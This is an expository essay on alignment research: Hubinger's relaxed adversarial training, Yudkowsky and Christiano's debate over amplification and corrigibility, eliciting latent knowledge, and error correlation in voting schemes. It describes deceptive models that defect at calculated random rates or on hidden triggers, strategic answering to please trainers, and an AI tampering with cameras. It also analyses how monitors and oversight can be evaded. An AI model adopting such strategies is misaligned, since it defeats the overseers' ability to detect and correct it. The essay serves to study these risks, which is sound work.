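With guidance from Christiano, Evan Hubinger worked out the idea in more detail in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. *Inner alignment* is the problem of ensuring that the objective a model pursues internally matches the one used to train it. Hubinger starts with three steps:

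1. The amplified model, Amplify^H(M), proposes a pseudo-input α on which the model M is especially likely to act unacceptably.
2. Amplify^H(M) judges whether M really would be unacceptable on inputs that fit α.
3. If so, training penalises M.

A penalty with only two values treats every pseudo-input as equally important, although some describe situations that are far more likely to occur. Hubinger therefore estimates the probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment. Write x for an input drawn from the situations that M will meet once it is in use, and C for the event that M acts unacceptably on x. Then

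P(C) ≈ max over α of P(x fits α) × P(C, given that x fits α)

In training, the tester proposes α, a description of possible inputs. Amplify^H(M) estimates the probability that an input fits α and the probability that M acts unacceptably if it does, and M's penalty is the product of the two. For example, if there is a 2% chance that an input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and a 95% chance that M then acts unacceptably, the penalty is 1.9%. This makes it less important to ban unfair descriptions, since an absurd one receives a very low probability.

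The product is the probability that x fits α and M fails, so it can't exceed the total probability of failure, but it can be lower. Suppose M fails whenever either of two separate triggers appears, each with a 1% chance, and never fails otherwise. A description of one trigger gives an estimate of 1%, although the true figure is about 2%. The estimate is exact only if the best description covers all the failures. The tester could always submit "any input on which M fails", but the estimator would then have to work out the total probability of failure without the tester's help.

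Hubinger also calculated what ordinary testing can show about a model that fails at random. Suppose M behaves acceptably on all n training steps, and that before training every possible failure rate seemed equally likely. The probability of at least one failure in m steps of deployment is then

m / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean training steps, the risk over a thousand steps of deployment is about 0.1%. Over a million steps it is 50%, and over a billion it is 99.9%. If a disaster requires two failures, the risk is roughly squared, so 0.1% becomes one in a million.

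These figures require training and deployment to look exactly alike, and a deceptive model will search for differences, such as the date. Hubinger also considered a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproven. A tester knew that RSA-2048 had factors but couldn't show that a proof of the hypothesis existed.

A deceptive model that cannot distinguish training from deployment can still misbehave at random, in case training is over. In Hubinger's calculation, the model gains only if it never misbehaves in training and then misbehaves at least once in deployment. With n = 1,000,000 training steps and m = 1,000 deployment steps, its best strategy is to misbehave about once in a million steps. If it gets through training without misbehaving, the chance that it misbehaves in deployment is m / (m + n), or about 0.1%, which is almost the same as for the model that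 fails by accident. Keeping deployment indistinguishable from training would therefore limit even a deceptive model, but only if deployment is much shorter than training.

### What the overseer must know about the model

Hubinger's scheme uses an amplified copy of M to oversee M, so a malign M may hide the problem. Like Christiano, he suggests having an older version that the developers already trust check newer versions before they become capable enough to deceive it. If it found a problem in the latest of 64 versions, it could use binary search to find where the problem began in six steps. The developers would then retrain from just before that point. This needs to work only for models that their training actually produces, not for every malign model that could exist.

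Even a trustworthy overseer has to meet four conditions:

- When it estimates that the risk is low, the risk really is low.
- For every dangerous model, some description would convince it of the danger.
- The tester can find that description without too much difficulty.
- Developers can find a safe model, also without too much difficulty, that the overseer can confidently recognise as safe.

Caution helps meet the middle two conditions. If the overseer is suspicious of anything it can't understand, a dangerous model fails unless it can make itself look convincingly safe, and the tester only has to raise a plausible doubt. But such an overseer also rejects safe models that it can't understand. Hubinger considers the last condition the most critical, because a model has to be capable, safe and transparent enough to prove its safety. He concludes that Amplify^H(M) must know more about M than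 M does, at least on the questions that matter for oversight.

That knowledge would also have to cover future conduct. A model that is harmless now may become deceptive when it has more time to think. Another may have learned to predict what the overseer would reject, and misbehave only when it expects the overseer to miss it.

A reader objected that penalising M according to the overseer's judgement could itself produce deception, since training rewards M for looking acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern. He hoped to apply the penalty early, before M became deceptive, so that developers would only have to stop M from fitting the flaws in the overseer's judgement. The penalty could enforce a condition that is easy to check and rules out deception. One candidate is *myopia*, which roughly means that the model pursues only its immediate task, not any later advantage it could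 gain by behaving well now.

Hubinger also suggested building M with separate parts for its model of the world, its planning method and its objective, so that the overseer could check the objective directly. Shah was somewhat sceptical because he expected that intelligent systems could work in many ways that don't divide up like this. Hubinger's other option is a model that only predicts and has no objective. People would use its knowledge to guide their own decisions, though Hubinger worried that such a system might not be competitive.

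### Shah's objections to worst-case guarantees

Shah supported research on all three of Christiano's techniques but saw little reason to expect a strong argument that any model is safe in the worst case. He thought that a tester with enough extra information might find every way an agent could fail, but that it would be much harder for the developers to know that the tester had found them all.

Shah and Christiano mostly argued about how much computation verification would take. Shah considered the need for a specification a deal-breaker unless another method supplied one. He thought guarantees could in theory be passed from one model to the next, but that this would take a great deal of computation, since most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification. Here the specification is a model of an amplified overseer. Christiano replied that running this model would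 take only somewhat more computation than running the agent, so the computation needed for verification should also increase only somewhat.

Shah then said he worried that a worst-case guarantee might need orders of magnitude more consultations than training does, and that a complex environment would widen the gap. Christiano thought this depended on the property being verified. Verification might add relatively few consultations if almost any model could have the property after a small change and most of the model's capacity went to useful behaviour. Shah agreed that the number of consultations was not a clear obstruction.

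A network with random weights is not malign, because it can't plan anything, so the property is easy to satisfy in that sense. It is less clear that the property is still easy to satisfy, or to prove, once training has produced a capable planner that can model its overseer.

Shah expected transparency tools to improve safety but not guarantee it, because nobody could be sure that the tools reveal every failure in a form people understand. He also thought Christiano was assuming, in his argument about training data, that AI systems generalise poorly to new situations. Christiano said he wasn't. He argued that a model may act intelligently in new situations, but the machinery it uses to do so must have done something during training, because training is the only source of its intelligence. Shah found this explanation clearer, but it doesn't answer his doubt about whether people could understand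 everything the tools show.

Christiano still aimed for a very high standard in his later *My research methodology*. He calls an AI *egregiously misaligned* if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most possible ways of preventing this depend on what neural networks learn and how they generalise. He wants training methods that work regardless, so that nobody can tell a plausible story in which the method produces an egregiously misaligned system.

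### Verification and interpretability in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate the probability of catastrophe from a model's internal structure. This work pursues part of the verification programme without requiring a formal proof. Its researchers want *mechanistic* estimates, which never assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. ARC illustrates how these differ from estimates that do assume this with the task of estimating an average score over the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, where each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

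Suppose you check 1,000 out of about a billion numbers and find 520 even cases and 480 odd ones. If each even case scores +1 and each odd one −1, the total is 40, and ordinary sampling gives an average of 0.04. A mechanistic estimate treats the unchecked scores as adding up to zero unless there is a structural reason why they shouldn't, so its average is 40 divided by about a billion, which is almost zero. By the same rule, an overseer would learn almost nothing about a model's other answers from a thousand harmless ones.

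ARC conjectures that for any network design, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling when averaged over networks with random weights. Its researchers have found one for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network. This estimator calculates the distribution of values in each layer in turn, and estimates the network's average output more efficiently than sampling does.

Unlike a random model, a trained model contains structure built by training, possibly including a hidden trigger, and the estimator would need to take this structure into account. According to one of ARC's researchers, the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Most cryptographers also believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing more than running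 it would. If a model's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training.

ARC has spent little time on realistic inputs or on defining the behaviour that training should reward. Work on its optional tool for detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons is mostly on hold, and nobody has stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture. Even a working estimator would provide a probability instead of a guarantee.

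Developers already use some tools from transparency research, but these tools fall well short of what Hubinger's scheme needs. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) announced that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. It had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic is starting to base its monitoring of models in use on tools of this kind. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

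Such a monitor can help without fully explaining the model, since it only has to detect some malign plans as they form. Hubinger's overseer needs positive evidence that a model is safe, and the absence of an alarm provides little such evidence if the monitor could have missed a malign plan.

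## The case that amplification would not stay aligned

Adversarial training, verification and transparency all work better with an amplified overseer that is aligned and knows more than the model it checks. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that Christiano had no way to build such an overseer. Yudkowsky had raised objections one at a time, but each answer seemed to make another difficulty worse. He could not find a consistent set of choices (how clever the people are, how long each of them works, how exactly the model copies them) under which the whole scheme would work.

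Christiano answered point by point. The two continued the argument in the comments on Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views.

### A bureaucracy of well-meaning people

Yudkowsky started from the claim that a system made of aligned parts can still be misaligned, which he expected Christiano to accept. He illustrated it with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. Searle argued that the room doesn't understand Chinese because the person doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese anyway, and that the person inside therefore has no say in its replies and couldn't, for example, make it order a dish they like.

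When Yudkowsky asked what a very large amplified system would look like before distillation, Christiano described people who each work for one day and pass messages along without seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Suppose ten thousand clerks each carry out one step of a calculation that designs a city's rail signalling software. The clerks may all care about the passengers and have permission to change a step that looks wrong, but if none of them understands the calculation, none can tell that it is adding a way to disable the manual override.

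The failure can also have a less sinister cause. In an example from Zhu's FAQ, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of agents proposes increasing the number of views. A second group, which doesn't know why anyone wants more views, gets them by counting each view three times.

Christiano replied that he had never relied on the rule that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures inside a system. He hoped to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing new ones, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents can set off harmful optimisation themselves. For example, if the clerks generate a million plans and keep the one they like best, they may end up with the one that misleads them most.

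This reply narrows the dispute to whether people can do hard intellectual work in small steps without starting a search of that kind. Christiano saw the dispute as a disagreement about how far thinking can be divided, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. Zhu's FAQ lists it among the main open problems, framed as whether safe decomposition is possible without building an aligned AI out of "human transistors". Yudkowsky's argument shows that the clerks' good intentions are no evidence of success, so each way of combining them needs its own safety argument. It doesn't show that safe decomposition is impossible.

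Christiano also wanted to divide work for security, but this may leave each copy of the agent with too little information to notice that the whole system is doing harm. In his 2016 proposal for security amplification, no single copy reads the whole message. Different copies handle separate words and pass on abstract descriptions. If the agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire", an attacker has to engineer a situation in which some copy puts the phrase together. Christiano later added that this technique can't work by itself, though he still found the general approach plausible.

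### What an inexact copy might contain

Distillation raises a separate problem, because the trained model may learn more than the behaviour it was supposed to copy. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test whether a program solves the cube, but it is much harder to test whether it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out radio signals.

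Amplification interested Yudkowsky mostly because exact imitation of a person would avoid this problem. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person has that person's properties and no others. But he thought imitating a person exactly was harder than outperforming them. For example, a program that plays Go exactly like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is harder to build than one that beats him. An AI that could imitate people perfectly would therefore already be dangerously capable, and its developers would need it before they could begin the first round of amplification.

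Whether an inexact copy is safe depends on how it differs from the original. If it is just like Christiano but with an IQ five points lower, it probably won't hide radio transmitters in its programs. But if all anyone knows is that people can't tell it from a human, it could have any harmful property that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said he didn't depend on it. He relied on informed oversight to recognise hidden side effects and on worst-case techniques to find the inputs that trigger them. He wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". In his view, the copies could make many mistakes, as long as becoming less competent didn't make them misaligned.

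Zhu's FAQ compares this oversight to a tax audit. The amplified overseer examines a few of the agent's actions, chosen at random, in great detail and penalises any subversion severely. Suppose subversion earns the agent 1 point if it escapes notice, and the overseer checks one action in 1,000. Subversion then raises the agent's expected score unless the penalty is at least 999 points. This calculation assumes that every audit detects any subversion present, which informed oversight has to achieve. It also assumes that the agent cares about its score, and an agent waiting for an opportunity to act after training might not.

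The two men had also discussed training about a million different predictors of human behaviour and testing them against real people wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated, without much confidence, that this would take 14 million samples for each bad predictor, each requiring a person to think for a day. Christiano believed a small fixed number would be enough. But he had already become pessimistic about the method for other reasons, and he thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly leave a safe project unable to compete.

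### Squiggles and neutral optimisers

Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a model learns. These are places where an input looks ordinary but the model behaves in a way nobody intended. For example, altering a photograph of a bird too slightly for people to notice can make an image classifier label it a bicycle with great confidence.

Justin Gilmer and colleagues found such errors in a very simple problem. They trained a network to tell whether a point in a high-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no mistakes on 10 million random test points. But the boundary it had learned was wrong along most of its axes, so it would misclassify some points on both spheres that the random testing had missed.

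Such errors matter more when a powerful search uses the model's judgments, because the search can exploit the errors, as the transit planner exploited the rider survey.

Yudkowsky did not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove the squiggles. A more intelligent optimiser might, but its developers would need to align it first. Developers can treat gradient descent as *neutral* because it only adjusts numbers and has no aims of its own that could affect the result. An optimiser that could reproduce human-level thinking without squiggles would have to be so powerful that developers could not assume the same of it.

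Christiano answered that in practice he was nearly always talking about gradient descent. In the very long run, he expected AI systems to take over training, and those systems would already have to be benign. Yudkowsky objected that if gradient descent leaves squiggles in the first such system, that system won't be a neutral trainer for the next. He also thought the first system would have to be very capable, because a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned mind with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years.

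Christiano's plan tries to avoid such a large jump by keeping the system in training only slightly smarter than the smartest aligned system available. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 amplification paper, guessed that Yudkowsky would say an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for building one with an IQ of 200, but that even the first, unintelligent system would need a learning algorithm powerful enough to produce dangerous optimisers inside it.

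Small gaps help in later rounds but not in the first. Zhu's FAQ suggests starting with a question-answering system trained on all of Wikipedia and limiting how long it can reflect, so that it can't do anything dangerous that people would fail to recognise. This would make the first round safer, provided such a limited system is still clever enough to build on.

### Retraining and safety margins

Christiano did not think unfamiliar inputs were a serious problem in themselves, because developers can keep retraining the model as its inputs change. In his scheme, the model trains on the strange inputs that the system produces. He also expected adversarial training to remove the errors in image classifiers if the models were large enough and had enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky would predict the opposite.

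Later experiments with images partly support Christiano. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained classifiers to resist small changes to photographs, then searched for larger changes that would still fool them. They allowed changes of up to 30 units, on a scale where two typical photographs are about 130 units apart. Random changes of that size did not affect what people saw, but the changes that fooled the classifiers also changed people's answers when they saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. Human vision therefore shares some of the classifiers' remaining weaknesses.

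This result is hard to extend to an AI overseer. To train against small changes, developers need to know which changes should make no difference. For photographs, they can use the distance between pixel values. Transit plans have no obvious equivalent, because changing one word in a maintenance rule might be trivial or fatal.

Christiano considered a different failure harder to deal with. Retraining can't help if a model fails only once but uses that failure to dismantle the system meant to correct it. He hoped to prevent this by leaving a very wide margin around catastrophic behaviour. For example, the transit planner would not have to judge which changes to the override software are safe if it never touched that software. A model would then have to follow an easy rule on every input, which is simpler than matching human judgment exactly.

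A wide margin makes the rule easier to learn but doesn't guarantee that the model follows it everywhere. A classifier can mistake a bird for a bicycle with complete confidence, even though the two objects aren't similar. Christiano still needs a way to find such errors or prove that there are none.

One reader also doubted that developers could isolate catastrophic behaviour when an AI system is helping with a task as large as preventing nuclear war, because avoiding catastrophe would then be part of all its reasoning. Developers could split the work into many small decisions and have several copies of the system vote on each, but this fails if the copies make the same mistake.

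Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how much work making the method reliable would take. Yudkowsky did not believe that a complicated recursive scheme would work on the first attempt, or after only six months of extra effort. Christiano said it didn't have to, since researchers could test it on smaller systems whose failures would do no lasting harm. He compared the project to writing a cryptography library, which takes a lot of work at first but stays secure as computers get faster if its users choose larger keys. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment is this kind of problem, and estimated that Yudkowsky was over 90% confident that it isn't.

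### Whether corrigibility corrects itself

Even small distortions could build up over many rounds. Zhu's FAQ describes a well-meaning assistant that delegates oversight to another, which delegates to a third, and so on through a hundred layers. The last assistant may have a badly distorted idea of what the operator wants. In response, Christiano proposes passing on corrigibility instead of a complete set of values. Each assistant would be extremely cautious about whether it is helping, and would ask its overseer whenever it is unsure what people would approve of.

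Christiano expected this caution to last because he thought corrigibility has a simple core that a model can learn easily, and that a system which is already fairly corrigible will act to become more so. He pointed out that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want an assistant to kill them. A planner that starts anywhere near the right idea will therefore ask its operators instead of manipulating them. He described this as a broad basin of attraction, like a valley in which a ball rolls back to the bottom after a small push.

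Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility probably has a simple core, but thought that training on human-labelled examples was very unlikely to find it. He compared making an AI corrigible to building a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime. That belief is easy to state, but it will conflict with everything else the AI learns about arithmetic, since 51 is 3 × 17. He thought deference was similarly unnatural, because almost any detailed way of thinking gives a mind reasons to stop deferring as it becomes more intelligent. A person raised to obey aliens who eat babies might do so for a while, but would probably stop after thinking more clearly.

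The comparison is questionable. Believing that 51 is prime is a factual mistake, and learning more will expose it. A later commenter replied that some modest values contain no such mistake, such as wanting everyone to have more resources and to decide for themselves how to use them. It isn't clear why greater intelligence would destroy a value like that.

Christiano replied that his plan didn't depend on a model learning to be corrigible in one situation and staying corrigible in another. He was interested in how to combine agents without introducing incorrigible optimisation, and in how much larger a model must be to do its job well while behaving corrigibly on every input. He also conceded that any safe method of amplification could probably be used to build a safe AI directly, though this would take a lot of resources. He called this "a great reason to think that amplification will be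 hard".

The hope that corrigibility corrects itself is therefore only part of the plan, and it applies to some errors better than others. If the planner is wrong about fares, it can ask the city and learn, but if it is wrong about what counts as manipulating the city, it may influence the answers it gets and never find out. Zhu raised the case of an agent that only pretends to be corrigible. Christiano agreed that such an agent is outside the basin and left it to the worst-case techniques.

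An honest assistant could also lead people to extreme conclusions through reasoning they approve of at every step. Zhu's FAQ describes this problem as potentially severe, but notes that a clever human assistant could do the same. In 2018 nobody had a formal definition of corrigibility that they could use to prove the basin of attraction exists. Christiano said he would be far more pessimistic about his whole programme if corrigibility turned out to be unlearnable or fragile.

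### Short contributions to long problems

Yudkowsky doubted that the copies' short contributions would add up to difficult thinking, even if every copy were exact and every person involved were trustworthy. He imagined agents that know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working when the day is over. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses second-derivative information. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain the method well enough for someone without calculus to use it.

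He thought the agents would either never invent the method or invent it by mechanically carrying out the steps of a program that understands calculus when none of them does. The second outcome is the Chinese Room Bureaucracy again, whose members cannot tell whether the method serves a good purpose.

Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a serious limit, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them had only a short time. Zhu's FAQ illustrates this with a calculation about Fermat's Last Theorem, a famously difficult result in mathematics. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years. Suppose also that someone 20 points lower always needs 100 years to make one year of the other person's progress. Someone with an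 IQ of 120 is three such steps down, and would need

2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years

The arithmetic is right, but the factors of 100 are guesses, and the conclusion depends on the factor being finite at every step. If a person with an IQ of 140 can't grasp certain ideas at all, more time won't help. The calculation also describes one person who remembers everything for two billion years. In a series of people who work for a day each, every person has to start from notes and can use only what they can learn from them that day.

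HCH is an idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves. Christiano's later "strong" version addresses the memory problem by letting the copies send each other messages and share an external memory that keeps growing. In an FAQ, Zhu compares the copies to ants in a colony and admits to some confusion about the details. Such a system could build a rocket even if no member knows calculus at the start. But individual ants don't understand what the colony is doing, so this solution to the memory problem makes the bureaucracy problem worse.

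Some knowledge is also hard to write down. Yudkowsky argued that a person who can reason aloud about Go, but can't develop an intuition by playing it, lacks an essential part of general intelligence. HCH could play Go by searching through all possible moves, but it couldn't translate between languages that way. According to Zhu's FAQ, Christiano thought that at some point people would have to accept that one thing commonly leads to another, without breaking the pattern down further.

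Christiano's main answer was that the disagreement should be tested by experiment. He thought amplification could handle tasks that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation, and he wanted Yudkowsky to name simpler tasks on which their predictions would differ.

### What amplification could not reach

In 2020 Christiano himself described a limit, which he called *inaccessible information*. Information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check also learns to report it correctly. All other information is inaccessible. For example, a model might learn to predict what Alice will say next, and its developers can check each prediction against what she says. The model may also represent what Alice is thinking, because this helps it predict her words, but the developers have no direct way to extract or check that information.

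They could train the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts and reward answers that are plausible and consistent. Christiano's worry was that the model might learn to give whatever answer its trainers would like best. Write L(x, y) for the penalty that the model receives when it answers question x with y. A model that can predict L can always choose the answer with the smallest penalty:

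L(x, strategic answer) = min over y of L(x, y) ≤ L(x, honest answer)

An honest model therefore can't do better than a strategic one, and it does worse whenever the truth looks wrong to the people training it. Suppose they ask 1,000 questions and are mistaken about 20 of the answers. An honest model that knows the truth loses marks on those 20, while a strategic model loses none. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a comic example in which someone asks a language model for a superintelligent insight, hears that all problems are the fault of people on the other side, and is delighted.

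Christiano thought this would matter because so much useful knowledge is of this kind. He imagined a company that makes every decision by running tests on things it can easily measure. It would neglect everything else, so its code would become impossible to maintain and it would lose its customers' goodwill. People who could ask their AI systems only for accessible information might similarly lose out to AI systems that use everything they know to pursue their own goals.

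Amplification can narrow some of the gaps between people and the models they train, such as those in speed and experience. But Christiano did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a complete solution on its own, because a model would eventually learn something from experience that questioning and combining answers could never produce, and the distilled agents would never learn it. Yudkowsky's example of Go intuition raises a similar difficulty, though Christiano was mainly worried about whether aligned systems could keep up with unaligned ones.

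When a reader asked whether he had become more pessimistic, he said he hadn't. He was trying to identify the hard cases for amplification, and suspected they would be hard for other approaches too. He still considered amplification "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up", but he saw a significant chance that a solution would need completely different ideas, which would make most of its details obsolete.

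### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano led the language model alignment team at OpenAI before he moved to theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. ARC's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), came out that December and addressed the problem of inaccessible information. It considers an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is really happening. The prediction model has to take the tampering into account to predict the images correctly, so it has information about the tampering, and the problem is to train it to report that information to people.

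According to the center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, the main difficulty is learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report suggested many possible approaches and explained more precisely why the problem is hard. The problem is close to what Christiano had earlier called informed oversight, which his plan had always required. In 2018 he hoped that a smarter overseer with access to the agent's internal state could solve it. By the end of 2021 he was working on it as a separate problem, without assuming that amplification would solve it.

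The same month, on Daniel Filan's AXRP podcast, Christiano described a way AI might go wrong that resembles Yudkowsky's bureaucracy. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever seems to happen, and the person doesn't know whom to talk to or hold accountable. Christiano thought the most likely failure was gradual, with people having less and less idea what is going on.

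## Do errors multiply from round to round?

Critics worry that small faults in a model will build up over many rounds of amplification and distillation. Christiano hoped to remove them faster than they accumulate. Suppose the transit planner consults ten assistants, each of which independently has a 1% chance of sabotaging its answer, and one sabotaged answer is enough to ruin the plan. The chance of a ruined plan is then

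1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

A model that learns to imitate this planner will also fail about 10% of the time. In the next round, a planner with ten such assistants fails about 63% of the time, and one round later, failure is almost certain. A much better first model only delays this. If it fails once in a billion answers, the failure rate still reaches 63% after nine rounds, and the induction that is supposed to keep every agent benign no longer works.

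This is too pessimistic about ordinary mistakes, since a wrong cost estimate may change little and the person may notice it. But in October 2016 Christiano considered a worse case, in which a copy is benign with probability 1 − ε and otherwise acts as an adversary that can choose the most harmful mistake.

### Three copies and a vote

Engineers who need reliable results from unreliable computers can run a calculation three times and take the majority answer. Christiano's *reliability amplification* adapts this to decisions that have no single correct answer:

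1. Three copies of the agent discuss the problem for a while.
2. Each copy proposes an action.
3. Each copy votes for all the proposals it approves of.
4. A program picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If two or three of the copies are adversaries, which has a probability of about 3ε² (0.03% when ε is 1%), the vote is lost. If only one copy is an adversary, the result depends on whether the two benign copies can recognise each other's proposals as good. The table shows what happens to an initial error rate of 1%.

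| How often a lone adversary wins the vote | Error after the vote | Error after tenfold amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| One time in six | 0.5% | 5% |
| One time in three (pure chance) | 1% | 10% |

In the best case, a full round of voting and amplification turns an error rate of ε into about 30ε². Errors then shrink from round to round if they start below roughly one in thirty, and grow if they start above it. If voting only halves the error rate, errors grow every round. To keep a 1% error rate from growing, the benign copies have to defeat a lone adversary about 98% of the time.

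The developers could also vote several times before each amplification. Four halvings reduce the error sixteenfold, which is more than a tenfold amplification adds. But each extra layer of voting triples the number of copies, and copies that spend their time criticising proposals have less time to think about the problem. Christiano therefore compared what each step gains with what it costs. Suppose a vote divides the error rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while amplification multiplies the error rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. The combination makes progress on both if

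Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

If R is 2 and R′ is 10, the developers need about 3.3 votes for every amplification, so each vote can reduce capability by at most 30% of what one amplification adds. The whole procedure must also be efficient enough to use in training. Christiano called the condition plausible but "definitely not a sure thing", and thought cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach if reliability amplification didn't work well.

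Distillation by reward gives some protection without a vote. Suppose the overseer scores plans honestly 99% of the time and reverses the scores the other 1%. A good plan earns 0.99 on average and a harmful one 0.01, so an agent that maximises its expected reward always chooses the good plan, while an agent that imitates the overseer would produce the harmful plan 1% of the time. But the agent has to learn almost perfectly to get the full benefit, and training on reward doesn't help if the overseer always gives the same harmful plan a high score.

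### When voting works

Majority voting can keep a very long computation free of errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for one move at a time, repeating each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every alternative, and the run contained no wrong moves. If one response in a thousand is wrong and the errors are independent, a run without voting would contain about a thousand wrong moves. Requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of any wrong move in the whole run to about 0.1%.

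This puzzle suits voting unusually well. Every request included the strategy, and every move had one correct answer, so matching votes were easy to count. Christiano's copies, however, may have to choose among many good answers. In his example, an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting can't reduce the error rate below 1%.

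Plans that take several steps are harder still. One copy might want to extend a rail line, another to replace it with buses, and a third to raise fares first. If the group adopts the rail plan and only the copy that proposed it knows how to continue, the group depends on that copy for every later step. The copies therefore have to develop a shared plan that any of them could carry out.

Christiano also needed the copies to have similar abilities. Two people who deliberate with a malicious superintelligence will probably lose the argument, even with two of the three votes. A less extreme adversary could still persuade the others to choose the worse of the two benign proposals.

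Finally, the calculation assumes that every question carries the same small risk. One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that voting makes failure more likely on questions where the agent usually fails. If each copy fails on such a question 60% of the time, two or more of three copies fail 65% of the time. The reader also asked why an agent would turn incorrigible at random, regardless of the question. Christiano later used himself as an example, imagining that on one day in a million he would feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Copies of a neural network have the same parameters, so a fault in those parameters affects every copy.

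### Errors that copies share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. If the weaker checker repeats all of the stronger one's mistakes, both accept it 5% of the time.

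The same formula shows how much correlation Christiano's vote can tolerate. Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time and ρ is 0.3. Any two copies then fail together 0.31% of the time instead of 0.01%, so the vote fails at least that often. Tenfold amplification raises the error to at least 3%, three times the original rate. To keep the error from growing, ρ must be below about 0.09, even if two benign copies always defeat a lone adversary.

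Researchers have measured higher correlations than this, even between different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes:

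effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine judges, this gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, while Kohli predicted roughly 94% for independent judges with the same individual weaknesses. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but the expected number for independent judges is less than one.

Several experiments show that repeated runs of one model tend to make the same errors. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude stood in for individual voters and cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of them, so further runs could remove hardly any of its errors. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote of three Gemini runs on questions about videos scored 77.4, slightly below the 78.5 of an ordinary single call,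 because two or more runs often misread a scene in the same way.

Developers could try to make the copies think differently. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that eight attempts by one model count as only 2.6 independent votes when their correlation is 0.3, and that giving the attempts different strategies did not solve this problem in competition mathematics. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) found mixed results for planning tasks. When one model's majority choice was wrong, another run chose the same wrong plan in 24 of 25 cases. A different model repeated the original wrong choice in only 5 of 22 cases after a change in how it generated plans.

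Using models from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models by reading each model's judgments from its internal activity. With one method, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 for models in the same family to 0.26 for models in different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, that share rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as the difference between them.

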